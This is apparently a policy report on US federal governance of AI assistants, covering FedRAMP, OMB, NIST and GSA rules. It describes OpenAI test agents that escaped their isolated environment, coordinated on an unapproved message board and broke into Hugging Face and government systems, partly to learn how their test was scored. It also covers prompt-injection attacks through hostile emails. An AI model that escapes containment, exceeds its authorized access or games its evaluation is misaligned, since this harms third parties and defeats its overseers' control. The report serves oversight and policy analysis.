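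No test can measure the effect of the usage policy, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it on the department's systems. The policy was still a legitimate reason to choose another supplier. Judge Lin accepted that the department could pick any vendor it liked, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. It is harder to see why an honest disagreement over terms required banning all commercial dealings between Anthropic and defence contractors, including work unrelated to the military.

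Both laws allow an exclusion only when less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. Judge Lin found no sign in the department's record that it had considered any. The department could have kept an approved version of Claude, tested any replacement and had a second model ready. It now offers three companies' models on GenAI.mil, and an official told Vincent that it wants to avoid depending on a single vendor. Using several vendors reduces the damage any one of them can do by refusing a task, whatever its motives.

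The department's assessor also had a conflict of interest, much as one paid by the vendor does. Department regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while negotiating the contract with Anthropic and trying to win the dispute over it. The day after the formal determination, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

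Officials continued to treat Anthropic's models as useful. In April, the NSA reportedly began using the company's new Mythos model. Grok joined GenAI.mil in August despite the weaknesses that GSA had reportedly found. The department excluded Claude even though it had been through GSA's evaluations for USAi and the department's own tests.

The test results are still useful evidence about Claude's security for a civilian official considering it now, but they don't show how long the agency will be able to keep using it. In February, agencies began cutting off access to Claude on the day of the president's post, so an agency that builds a service around any one assistant needs a tested replacement.

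## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the rules after deployment

In July 2026, OpenAI's models caused a serious security incident when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Federal agencies continued to adopt OpenAI's models afterward. The Defense Department had excluded Claude a few months earlier, although no security incident had prompted that decision. ChatGPT Enterprise already had its FedRAMP certification at the time of the breach, so the case shows what the rules require when a certified provider's model does harm elsewhere.

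### The breach

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with their usual safeguards loosened, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face to find material related to the test. OpenAI's preliminary account, summarised in Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026), named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model among those involved. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its models as the source five days later.

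METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that models in separate experiments used the board to share exploits as they repeatedly compromised OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had therefore lost control of some agents inside its own network before the Hugging Face breach.

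OpenAI said the evidence suggested the models were narrowly focused on completing the test and weren't trying to harm Hugging Face. METR mostly agreed, but thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, not to steal the answers. The lack of malice is only slightly reassuring for agencies, which also give agents difficult tasks and restrict how they may complete them.

### The federal response

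On 23 July, FedRAMP director Pete Waterman said of companies that say they can't fix a known, exploitable, internet-exposed flaw within days, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace." He cited the breach as evidence that attacks now move too fast for human security teams alone, but announced no new enforcement. Nextgov/FCW's commentary *Compliance theater is over* (2026) made the same point about slow patching and periodic reviews.

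That is good advice for a company in Hugging Face's position, but OpenAI is also a FedRAMP provider, and its models carried out the attack. Waterman's reported remarks covered how vendors should defend themselves against such models, but not whether the breach mattered for a certified product that might contain one.

On 4 August, Nextgov/FCW reported that agencies could use the GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, weeks after one of them took part in the attack. Under FedRAMP's change rules, OpenAI normally only had to give notice of the new models.

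It is unclear whether FedRAMP, CAISI or any agency reviewed ChatGPT Enterprise because of the breach. FedRAMP can demand sensitive details about vulnerabilities during an investigation, and an authorizing official can reconsider an ATO without announcing it. If anyone did review the product, that didn't stop its spread. The Defense Department added ChatGPT Mil to GenAI.mil on 31 August. On 10 September, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced a multi-year agreement with GSA that removed the usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and halved the price of usage.

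### Executive Order 14409 and Directive 26-04

Two federal measures from June 2026 already dealt with AI and cyberattacks. The first was Executive Order 14409, which also set up the voluntary testing of models before release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directs agencies to harden government infrastructure against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security. It gives priority to defending the federal government's national security, military and civilian systems. It also creates a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate finding and fixing vulnerabilities, according to Converge Digest's *President Trump Orders AI Cybersecurity Push*.

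A draft of the order would have asked developers to give the government up to 90 days with a model before release. The final version cut this to 30 days after companies argued that the longer period would delay their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The government's influence may be greater than the word "voluntary" suggests. In late June, *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* (Washenko, 2026) reported that restriction under the line "So much for voluntary review." The restriction came before the breach, and testing a model before release doesn't show agencies what it does afterwards.

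The second measure was Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on 10 June. CISA (2026) requires civilian agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them defer less urgent ones. The priority depends on whether the vulnerable system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much technical damage it could do. Agencies had to update their policies by 7 August and must start meeting the directive's deadlines on 7 December.

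The directive doesn't bind contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with those that support or run agency systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) says that the directive covers cloud services with or without FedRAMP certification, and that each agency is responsible for compliance. For certified services, FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency and Binding Operational Directives* tells agencies not to contact providers individually, because FedRAMP collects the providers' answers for all agencies.

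Directive 26-04 would help an agency defend against an attack like the one on Hugging Face, since faster repairs leave an attacking agent fewer ways in. It is much less useful for finding out whether the agency's own assistant might behave like the attackers.

### Deadlines for vulnerabilities

After CISA's directive, FedRAMP (2026) moved the date its new vulnerability rules become mandatory from June 2027 to 7 December 2026. It said the monthly scans most providers relied on were no longer sufficient. A provider that misses the December date can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, which FedRAMP will disclose to all agencies. After 7 March, FedRAMP will revoke the certification. FedRAMP's *Emergency Test* (2026) set the same dates for all providers, including those with pilot certifications such as ChatGPT's.

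FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires providers to decide, for each vulnerability they find, whether an attacker could probably exploit it and whether hostile input from the internet could trigger it, and to rate the likely harm to agencies from 0 to 5. A vulnerability that could expose a very small amount of one agency's data rates a 2. One that could expose most of an agency's data rates a 4, or a 5 if it could do so at more than one agency.

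The provider must then reduce the risk and report its activity at least monthly to FedRAMP and every agency that uses the service. If it won't fully deal with a vulnerability within 192 days of evaluating it, it must list the vulnerability as "accepted" and explain why.

FedRAMP requires a prompt response but only recommends specific deadlines for evaluating and reducing vulnerabilities. The deadlines for reporting incidents are mandatory.

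| Class | Evaluate a new vulnerability | Then reduce the most dangerous kind | First report of an incident rated 3 to 5 | First report of an incident rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 days | 4 days | 6 hours | 1 business day |
| C | 5 days | 2 days | 1 hour | 24 hours for a 2, 1 business day for a 1 |
| D | 2 days | 12 hours | 15 minutes | 1 hour |

A Class C provider can therefore spend a week on its most dangerous vulnerability and still meet both recommendations. Waterman's speech was stricter than the rules, under which a provider that misses a recommended deadline doesn't automatically lose its certification.

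### Deadlines for incidents

FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* requires a provider to report an incident only if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. The provider must email FedRAMP, notify each directly affected agency through that agency's own procedure, and post an update for other customers in the online repository that holds its certification documents. The first report describes the incident, its timeline, the data involved, the agencies probably affected and the recovery plan. For serious incidents at Class C, updates are due every six hours, and a final report is due within six hours of recovery.

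The one-hour deadline starts only after the provider has decided that the incident is reportable. It must decide "promptly", which FedRAMP defines as "Without unnecessary delay." A provider that needs three days to establish whether an intruder saw agency data could report on the fourth day and be on time. FedRAMP does prevent delay in rating the harm, because a provider that doesn't rate it promptly must treat the incident as a 5.

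The older rules gave providers one hour to report all suspected and confirmed incidents, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures*. FedRAMP thought providers were under-reporting because those rules were too broad and unclear, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Proposes Major Overhaul of Incident Reporting Requirements, Solicits Feedback* (2026). The new rules also require FedRAMP to check on providers that seem to report too little. Agencies may well get more information from a narrower duty if companies comply with it, but the companies will have to judge whether doubtful cases qualify.

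The new incident rules take effect on 1 January 2027 for services that are already certified. Providers on the 20x route, including OpenAI, have until their first independent assessment after that date to comply. OpenAI could have adopted the rules early but didn't have to follow them in July 2026.

### Which events a provider would have to report

Suppose the rules are fully in force, and the benefits agency uses a Class C assistant. The provider's duties would depend on what went wrong:

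| Event | Report as an incident? | Include in the monthly vulnerability report? |
|---|---|---|
| A bug shows one agency's chats to another agency | Yes | Yes |
| A researcher finds the bug before anyone uses it | Recommended, if rated 4 or 5 and reachable from the internet | Yes |
| A bug only takes the service offline | No | Yes |
| A hostile email makes the assistant send out a claimant's file | Yes | Probably |
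| Testers find that such emails work repeatedly | Recommended, on the same conditions as the researcher's bug | Probably |
| The same model attacks another company during a test | No, unless it also puts agency data at risk | Unclear |

The rules fit the software bug best. Their main oddity is that a provider could rate an outage at several agencies as a 5, because FedRAMP's rating scale counts lost service as harm, and still not have to report it as an incident. An agency whose staff depend on the assistant would need to cover outages in its contract.

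A successful theft by prompt injection is the easy case. The theft of one claimant's file would probably be rated 2, which gives the provider 24 hours. But the provider has to discover the theft first, which is hard when the logs show only permitted actions. The agency may well notice it before the provider.

A prompt injection that only testers have used is harder to classify. It fits FedRAMP's definition of an internet-reachable vulnerability well, because the definition includes systems with no direct internet connection if they act on input from the internet. FedRAMP's example is an old attack in which a web form passes commands to a database. A hidden instruction in an email reaches the model in much the same way.

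The provider must also decide whether attackers are "likely" to succeed. FedRAMP defines "likely" only as "A reasonable degree of probability based on context". A single hostile email may be unlikely to work, but FedRAMP tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence against it. The chance of success over many emails is therefore the better basis for the decision.

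The harm rating is just as uncertain and affects the deadline more. For the same weakness, a provider that imagines one stolen file would choose a 2, while one that imagines an attacker emailing thousands of employees at several agencies could choose a 5. FedRAMP recommends reducing the risk within 48 days for a 2 and within two days for a 5.

It is also unclear when the provider has fixed the problem. A vulnerability stops counting as internet-reachable once the provider filters out the input that triggers it. Filtering works for a database command with a recognisable form. But the provider could block the wording of a prompt injection that testers reported and close the case, even though a reworded email might still succeed.

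The more honest choice would be to keep the general weakness open and, after 192 days, list it as accepted. Agencies would then have a written acknowledgement that hostile emails sometimes work, along with the provider's estimate of the harm. But they might not read it, because FedRAMP recommends that agencies review only accepted vulnerabilities rated above 2, except in special cases such as higher-risk systems.

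### When the harm is outside the government service

The Hugging Face breach was an incident in the broad legal sense, because the agents put another company's information and systems at risk without authority. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have had to report it to FedRAMP only if it had affected federal customer data or was likely to. OpenAI's account describes agents moving through its research systems, not the federal service. The breach might still have been reportable if one of those research systems had held an access key to the federal service, and it would have been up to OpenAI to check for one.

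It is less clear whether the breach revealed a vulnerability in ChatGPT Enterprise. FedRAMP lists incident response and threat intelligence among the ways to find vulnerabilities, so a provider can learn about a weakness in its federal service from an event elsewhere. If the agents had exploited a flaw in software that the federal service also used, OpenAI would have had to treat it like any other flaw in that service.

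The model's behaviour is harder to fit into the definition. A tendency to get around restrictions to finish a task could help defeat security controls, and FedRAMP's definition covers unintentional weaknesses. But the definition concerns controls against an "unauthorized effort" to harm a system, and a vulnerability is likely exploitable only if a "likely threat actor" can reach it. Those terms normally describe an outsider attacking the service. FedRAMP's definitions don't address whether the service's own model can be the threat actor, so a provider could reasonably leave this behaviour out of its monthly report.

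On 28 September, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also accessed government systems. The Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publish much of their data, so accessing it isn't necessarily a breach. The attempt to hack the Education Department's website is more serious.

FedRAMP's reporting duty probably wouldn't cover even a successful attack of this kind. Federal customer data includes only what an agency supplies to the cloud service, not information on the agency's own website. A certified provider's model could therefore break into a federal agency without the provider having to report it under FedRAMP. The agency would itself have to report the attack under FISMA, but other agencies using the same model might not learn of it from that report.

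### Should the breach have affected the certification?

FedRAMP certified a service that protects agency data, and no public account suggests that the breach reached the service or its data. OpenAI had deliberately loosened the models' safeguards for the test, and a more capable model than GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The web version of ChatGPT for agencies offered only basic chat, with few of the tools an agent would need for a similar attack. On this view, the breach gave FedRAMP no more reason to suspend the certification than an accident in an unrelated OpenAI laboratory would have.

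Suspending it could also have done harm. Developers need to test dangerous abilities without the usual safeguards, and the public benefits when they disclose what goes wrong. If a company could lose its federal customers over a test accident, it would have a reason to test less or disclose less. Agencies would also have lost an approved tool, and some staff would probably have gone back to public chatbots.

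The opposing argument is that agencies got the same model, or at least one from the same family. Safeguards and limited tools make harmful behaviour less likely, but the breach was evidence of what the model might do when they fail. The comparison with basic chat also covers only part of the certified product, since agencies can build agents with their own tools on the API Platform. *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported warnings from former officials and security experts that agencies' adoption of AI could open similar paths into government networks.

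The breach also raised doubts about OpenAI as an operator. Its agents, which were supposedly isolated from each other, repeatedly compromised the company's own systems. Different staff and controls may protect the federal service, but an authorizing official would reasonably want to know which of them it shares with the compromised systems.

The first argument is convincing about the certification. A suspension would have been a blunt response to an event that isn't known to have exposed agency data. But the breach was still relevant to agencies. An official deciding whether to let GPT-5.6 run code on an internal network should know that a model from that family had recently broken out of a test environment, and should have OpenAI's explanation of why the same thing wouldn't happen there.

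OpenAI could have provided this when it added the model, since providers must summarise any new risks they have identified when they give notice of a significant change. FedRAMP could make the duty explicit by requiring providers to notify agencies when a model in a certified service, or a closely related model, causes a serious security incident anywhere. In the notice, providers would state which safeguards and tools differed and whether they had repeated the test in the federal configuration. Agencies using only basic chat could keep the notice on file, while those running agents could restrict network access until they had tested the model themselves.

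## AI-specific requirements: OMB memoranda, NIST overlays and GSA's contract clause

FedRAMP wrote its rules for every kind of cloud service, which is partly why they are poorly suited to a model that behaves in unintended ways. Three other sets of federal requirements deal with AI directly. OMB, the White House's management office, tells agencies how to use and buy AI, NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, and GSA has written a contract clause for AI vendors. As of early December 2026, none of these requires testing an ordinary AI office assistant with hostile emails before staff start using it. GSA's clause comes closest, because it lets the government run such a test on the finished product.

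### OMB's rules for high-impact AI

On 3 April 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It covers how agencies use AI, and its strictest rules apply only to "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights, privacy or safety, their access to things like housing, credit or government benefits, or certain critical assets. The rules don't apply to national security systems.

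Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for these uses. An agency must test the AI before deploying it, assess its likely impact in writing and monitor it after deployment. It must also train the people who operate the AI, provide suitable human oversight, give affected people a way to appeal, and consult users and the public. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the AI for that purpose.

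OMB wants the tests to reflect what will happen in real use. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model may send it questions and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. Either method would work for a hijacking test. But OMB doesn't tell agencies to attack the AI, so a benefits agency could run several hundred honest claims through a model, find the answers accurate and meet the requirement. The monitoring duty is a little more helpful because it covers security as well as performance, and an agency that takes it seriously would have a reason to test again after the model changes.

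Most office assistants probably fall outside these rules. When the benefits agency's caseworker asks which emails need a reply, the answer doesn't decide anyone's claim. If the same assistant recommended which claims to refuse, and caseworkers usually followed the recommendation, the use would be high-impact. The use could also become high-impact without any change to the software. Caseworkers who are short of time might stop opening the medical file and rely on the assistant's summary, which would then be a principal basis for the decision.

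The definition of high-impact AI is a poor guide to security risk because it concerns how people use an AI's output, not what the assistant can read or send. The EchoLeak attack did not depend on Copilot making any decisions. An agency can therefore correctly classify its assistant as low-impact and skip the testing required for high-impact AI, even if the assistant can read every email its staff receive.

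Even high-impact uses can be exempt from some of the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track waivers and report them to OMB. Small, temporary pilots are also exempt if the officer certifies them, although agencies should still follow the practices where they can. This exemption is reasonable for a trial with twenty volunteers, but less so if they all have access to claimants' files, because an attack needs to succeed against only one of them.

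### Compliance, and the people to do it

Agencies have done much of the paperwork, including compliance plans such as GSA's. The testing is harder for outsiders to see, as with the Energy Department's unfinished assessment of Grok.

Oversight also takes staff, and some agencies have fewer than before. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff.

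Rojas was talking about AI in general, not about high-impact uses, so the remark doesn't show that the department is breaking OMB's rules. M-25-21 also requires only oversight suited to the use, not a person's approval of every output. But a department that can't spare reviewers for routine work will struggle to find them for benefit decisions. It could ask its chief AI officer for a waiver on the ground that human review impedes operations, but that would remove the safeguard from the uses where mistakes do the most harm.

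As an alternative to human review, Rojas proposed that agents have "minimal privileges, minimal role" and run without a person only where the agency has analysed its networks, manages risk well and monitors continuously. This is close to FedRAMP's approach of limiting the damage and would help, but it would also remove the caseworker who could refuse to approve a suspicious message.

Other officials at the same event disagreed or had found a different compromise. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models and monitors them continuously so that it can trust their output. Limiting the number of models greatly reduces the testing needed, since each new model needs its own set of results.

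### OMB's rules for buying AI

A second memorandum from the same day, M-25-22 (*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*), covers purchasing. Agencies have had to apply it to new solicitations since the autumn of 2025. Contracts must bar a vendor from training its public or commercial models on an agency's non-public data without explicit consent. Agencies should also include terms that let them test and monitor the product during the contract and protect them from depending on one supplier.

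The memorandum doesn't cover common commercial products that merely include some AI, such as word processors. This exception makes sense for a spelling checker, but the case for exempting Copilot is less clear, because agencies buy it for the AI even though Microsoft sells it as an addition to word processors and email. An agency that read the exception broadly could leave out the testing terms for the assistant with the widest access to its files.

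The third memorandum, M-26-04 of 11 December 2025, implements President Trump's July 2025 order that agencies buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. OMB told agencies to update their purchasing procedures by 11 March 2026 and to put the principles into contracts for language models. At a minimum, agencies must get from the vendor an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report bad outputs. They can ask for more, including how the vendor evaluated the model for bias.

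This memorandum may do more for security testing than the other two. Many vendors report jailbreak and prompt injection tests in their system cards, so an agency that collects a card for political reasons may also get some attack results. Under the memorandum, an agency would have had a reason to refuse Grok 4 in July 2025, when xAI released the model without a card. But OMB doesn't require a card to include attack success rates, and a vendor could satisfy an agency with a card that covers only accuracy and bias.

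### How an overlay changes a control

NIST is building on SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that agencies already have to apply. It is writing overlays, which adjust the controls for a particular technology or setting. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, creating an overlay can involve selecting controls from the catalogue, modifying them for particular risks, adding guidance and setting values that the catalogue leaves to each organisation, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities.

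NIST published a concept paper for the AI overlays in August 2025. The project was called COSAiS until October 2026, when NIST renamed it COSIS to follow the president's order on "Super Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists five planned use cases:

- generative assistants based on language models;
- predictive AI, which estimates outcomes from past data;
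- single agents;
- groups of agents working together;
- security controls for developers.

For federal offices, the first and third overlays matter most, but NIST started with the second. In an annotated outline from January 2026, NIST (2026) planned a general volume on methods, followed by one each on predictive AI, generative AI, developers and agents, in that order. The general and predictive AI volumes were due as public drafts by the end of June 2026, and the whole series in 2027, "pending available resources".

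On 2 December 2026 the project page still listed no draft for generative assistants, which agencies are already deploying. The newest draft was the January outline, so NIST appears to have missed its June date even for predictive AI. Agents, the systems that can send a file once hijacked, come last in the plan. NIST may have started with predictive AI because it is older and better understood, and the method can carry over to the later volumes.

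### Least privilege, worked through

The January outline uses AC-6, the control on least privilege, to show what an entry will look like. An entry first records whether NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems already includes the control. That set includes AC-6, and NIST assumes that agencies have the set in place, so the overlay only has to cover what AI adds.

NIST lists the lifecycle stage for AC-6 as continuous, so the control applies while an organisation trains, deploys and maintains the model. NIST also notes that an agency may manage access to the AI through its existing system for staff accounts.

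The last part is the adjustment, in which NIST keeps the requirement's wording and adds guidance saying an organisation should work out the minimum access for "users, services, models, and pipelines". One of the outline's two scenarios is software that screens job applications. Under this guidance, the model could read applications and record a score, but it would not need access to the payroll system or permission to edit the data it learns from.

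The word "models" in that list is useful because an assistant that searches a mailbox usually works with the caseworker's own permissions, so an assessor who checks those permissions finds nothing wrong. If the overlay for generative AI treats the model as a separate holder of access rights, the assessor can ask what the model needs for the task. To summarise the morning's mail, it has to read messages but not send them. Removing the right to send would stop the assistant from following the hidden instruction to forward a medical report, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak, which sent no email.

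Judging by the 11 controls in the outline's summary table, a provider that passes today could mostly expect to pass with the overlay too. For ten of them, NIST proposes only new discussion. For the other, on vulnerability scanning, it would also set one of the values the control leaves blank. It doesn't propose changing the requirement itself in any of them. But these are samples, and guidance can influence how assessors read a control.

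NIST also lists nearly 50 other controls and enhancements that it might include. One is output filtering, which could catch data as it leaves a system. Another is penetration testing, which is not in NIST's moderate set and so would be a new requirement for agencies that follow only that set. But this would not require adversarial testing of the model unless NIST told testers to use hostile documents. NIST is well placed to do so because it builds the overlays by matching controls to its catalogue of attacks on AI, which includes indirect prompt injection.

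### What FedRAMP would have to do

A finished overlay won't bind anyone by itself. In the outline, organisations apply its controls "on an as-needed basis". An agency could use it for the parts of an assistant that it configures itself, such as the tools and the document store. For the overlay to apply to the parts the vendor controls, FedRAMP would have to add it to its rules.

Applying NIST's overlay would be fairly simple in principle on the older Rev5 route, because Rev5 already consists of SP 800-53 controls. But FedRAMP stops granting new Rev5 certifications in June 2027, and NIST may not have finished the overlay by then. In that case, the overlay would mainly affect the yearly assessments of services that already hold a certification.

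For 20x, FedRAMP could add the overlay's controls to the lists of related controls beside its Key Security Indicators, as it did with other controls in October. That would be quick, but providers could still choose how to meet each indicator. A stronger option is a new indicator on how the model behaves when it reads hostile content, with instructions to assessors on what evidence to collect. FedRAMP would also have to decide which certification classes the requirement applied to, because NIST's outline assumes a moderate-impact system, which fits Class C best.

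FedRAMP can do any of this without waiting for NIST. Its director could require an attack success rate next year and revise the method when NIST publishes the overlay, although providers might then have to build separate sets of tests for FedRAMP and NIST.

### GSA's contract clause

GSA's clause, numbered 552.239-7001 in its purchasing regulation (GSAR), is the only one of these instruments that puts duties directly on vendors. GSA published a first draft on 6 March 2026 and a second on 17 June, and received more than 75 comments on the second. It then issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before the formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contracting officers could use the clause at once and that it took effect on 19 October. Adding it to existing contracts is optional.

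According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, assistant, agent or similar product that handles government data and has a language model as a material feature. It expressly includes document and productivity tools, so Copilot isn't exempt for being part of a word processor. The clause doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally.

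GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue through which agencies buy many of these assistants. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the June draft was also meant for GSA's other government-wide contracts. An agency that buys an assistant under its own contract would have to copy the terms into that contract to get the same rights. OpenAI's agreement with GSA dates from September, so agencies that buy under it get these rights only if a contracting officer changes the agreement or the catalogue's new terms apply to it.

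| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| AI inside other products | Exceptions for embedded commercial products and incidental functions | Covers productivity tools if the language model is a material feature |
| Subcontractors | Duties depended on their role | Duties apply if they handle government data |
| Choosing subcontractors | "Due diligence" | "Best efforts" to vet them |
| Bias | "Unbiased AI principles", with a ban on embedding partisan judgments | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
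| Suspension by the government | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |

The June entries on embedded products come from PubKGroup, which publishes news on government contracts, and most of the others come from Will's comparison of the drafts.

### The right to test

Under the clause, the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of the model. It can check whether the model is safe, truthful and unbiased, whether it produces "unsolicited ideological content", and any "other factors" the government chooses. The list doesn't name security, but testing the model with hostile emails fits under safety, and "other factors" would cover it anyway.

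Zava's (2026) blog post for private buyers, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that the government may run these tests on the system as the vendor has deployed and configured it for users. The contractor must make its best efforts to supply tools and interfaces for this. Such testing is considerably more useful to an agency than CAISI's tests, which don't cover the finished product.

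The clause covers automated assessments, so a vendor could object to a team of people attacking the product by hand. The "best efforts" wording also leaves room for a vendor to say that its product can't support a particular test. The clause creates a right to test, but it doesn't require the agency or the vendor to test anything before staff log in.

BSA, a software industry association, objected to this right for a different reason. In July it asked GSA to rely on widely available evaluation methods "in lieu of undisclosed, bespoke government standards". The March draft had allowed tests with undisclosed methods, according to *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026), a post on the legal blog Subject to Inquiry. BSA has a good case on bias, because a vendor can't answer an accusation of bias without knowing how the government measured it.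 For prompt injection, the government could publish its method and keep the attacks secret, as CAISI does with HijackEval.

### Changes of model

The clause also gives agencies more warning about new models than FedRAMP does. Before a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor while the old one still runs. The agency gets at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

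Suppose again that the benefits agency's old model obeyed one hostile email in 500 and the new one obeys one in 50. During the overlap, the agency could send 300 hostile emails to each model and raise an alarm if at least three succeeded. The new model would trigger the alarm about 94% of the time and the old one about 2%. FedRAMP's notice, by contrast, can arrive ten business days after staff have started using the new model.

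But the overlap depends on "reasonable efforts", which, as Zava notes, aren't a guarantee. It also applies when a vendor retires a model. If the vendor adds a new model and keeps the old one, staff can switch on the first day without starting a test period. If another company makes the model, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and try to arrange access to the successor when it can. An agency that buys an assistant built on several outside models could face several retirement dates in a year.

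A contractor must give a second notice, within seven calendar days, if a material change increases bias, weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes answers less accurate. The notice must describe the change, how the contractor evaluated its effects and what harm it found. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the problem, so a vendor that doesn't check for weaker resistance to hostile emails has nothing to report. FedRAMP's change rules have the same gap. However, a vendor that does test must disclose bad results in this notice, whereas it could more easily omit them under FedRAMP's rules.

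### Data, logs and incidents

The June draft gave the government ownership of its data and barred vendors from using it for training or commercial purposes, according to PubKGroup. M-25-22 already requires a similar ban on training, so the final clause very probably keeps the training ban. When a contract ends, the vendor must delete the data and document the deletion. This includes "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", according to Zava's quotation of the clause. Indexes matter because an assistant's search index can still hold a document's content after someone has deleted the file.

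FedRAMP's definitions also leave out a provider's own records of how customers use the service. To address this, GSA's clause adds a category, "government usage context", for records that result from the government's use of the model and reveal how the government works or what it is doing. For example, a rise in questions about one country could reveal an investigation, even if no single question did. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test at a GSA hearing in July.

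For agents, the contractor must provide a summary of the steps the system took and recorded, including which model it used and which sources it retrieved. After an attack like EchoLeak, investigators could use this summary to find the email that started it. FedRAMP's logging indicators don't require such a summary. But the duty covers only what the system already records, and if a product lacks a function when the vendor wins the contract, the vendor can promise its best efforts to build it later.

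The clause allows more time for reporting than FedRAMP does. The June draft required contractors to report incidents within 72 hours. The final clause gives them 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause, while FedRAMP's new rules will give a Class C provider one hour to report a serious incident. The two duties can also cover different events, because a vendor that made reasonable efforts and still lost a file to a hostile email may not have violated the clause. The Hugging Face breach falls outside FedRAMP's reporting rules and would probably fall outside the clause too.

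### Permitted uses

The March draft would have given the government a licence to use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". GSA published the draft a week after the president, during a dispute over almost the same wording, told agencies to stop using Claude. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that vendors attacked the licence, the draft's broad scope and its limits on foreign components. By June, GSA had pulled back from the licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

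The final clause overrides a vendor's terms of service where the two conflict. But it lacks the broad licence, so a vendor's ban on a particular use probably doesn't conflict with it. If that reading is right, civilian agencies can buy from a company with restrictions like Anthropic's, and the "any lawful use" policy applies only to the Defense Department. An agency should still read the vendor's usage policy before building a service on the assistant, because the clause doesn't guarantee that every lawful task is allowed.

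### Reactions

Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the June draft, and Microsoft and Nvidia also had serious objections to it. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) singled out the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the "unbiased AI principles". Nvidia argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely takes this approach for subcontractors. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, found "many improvements" in the final version but thought that parts of it could still keep companies out of the federal market.

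Civil society groups were mostly relieved. Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most of the language on unbiased AI, as reported in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the clause a significant improvement but warned that an official could still use its terms on accuracy to put political pressure on a vendor.

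Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and fears it could become code for content the government dislikes. This is also a problem for security testing, because the same sentence of the clause gives the government its right to test for safety. The government can also suspend a product at any time. If an agency first uses these powers to punish a model for its politics, vendors will have good reason to resist the next request for test access, even when the agency only wants to test the model with hostile emails.

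### Who could make a vendor share its results

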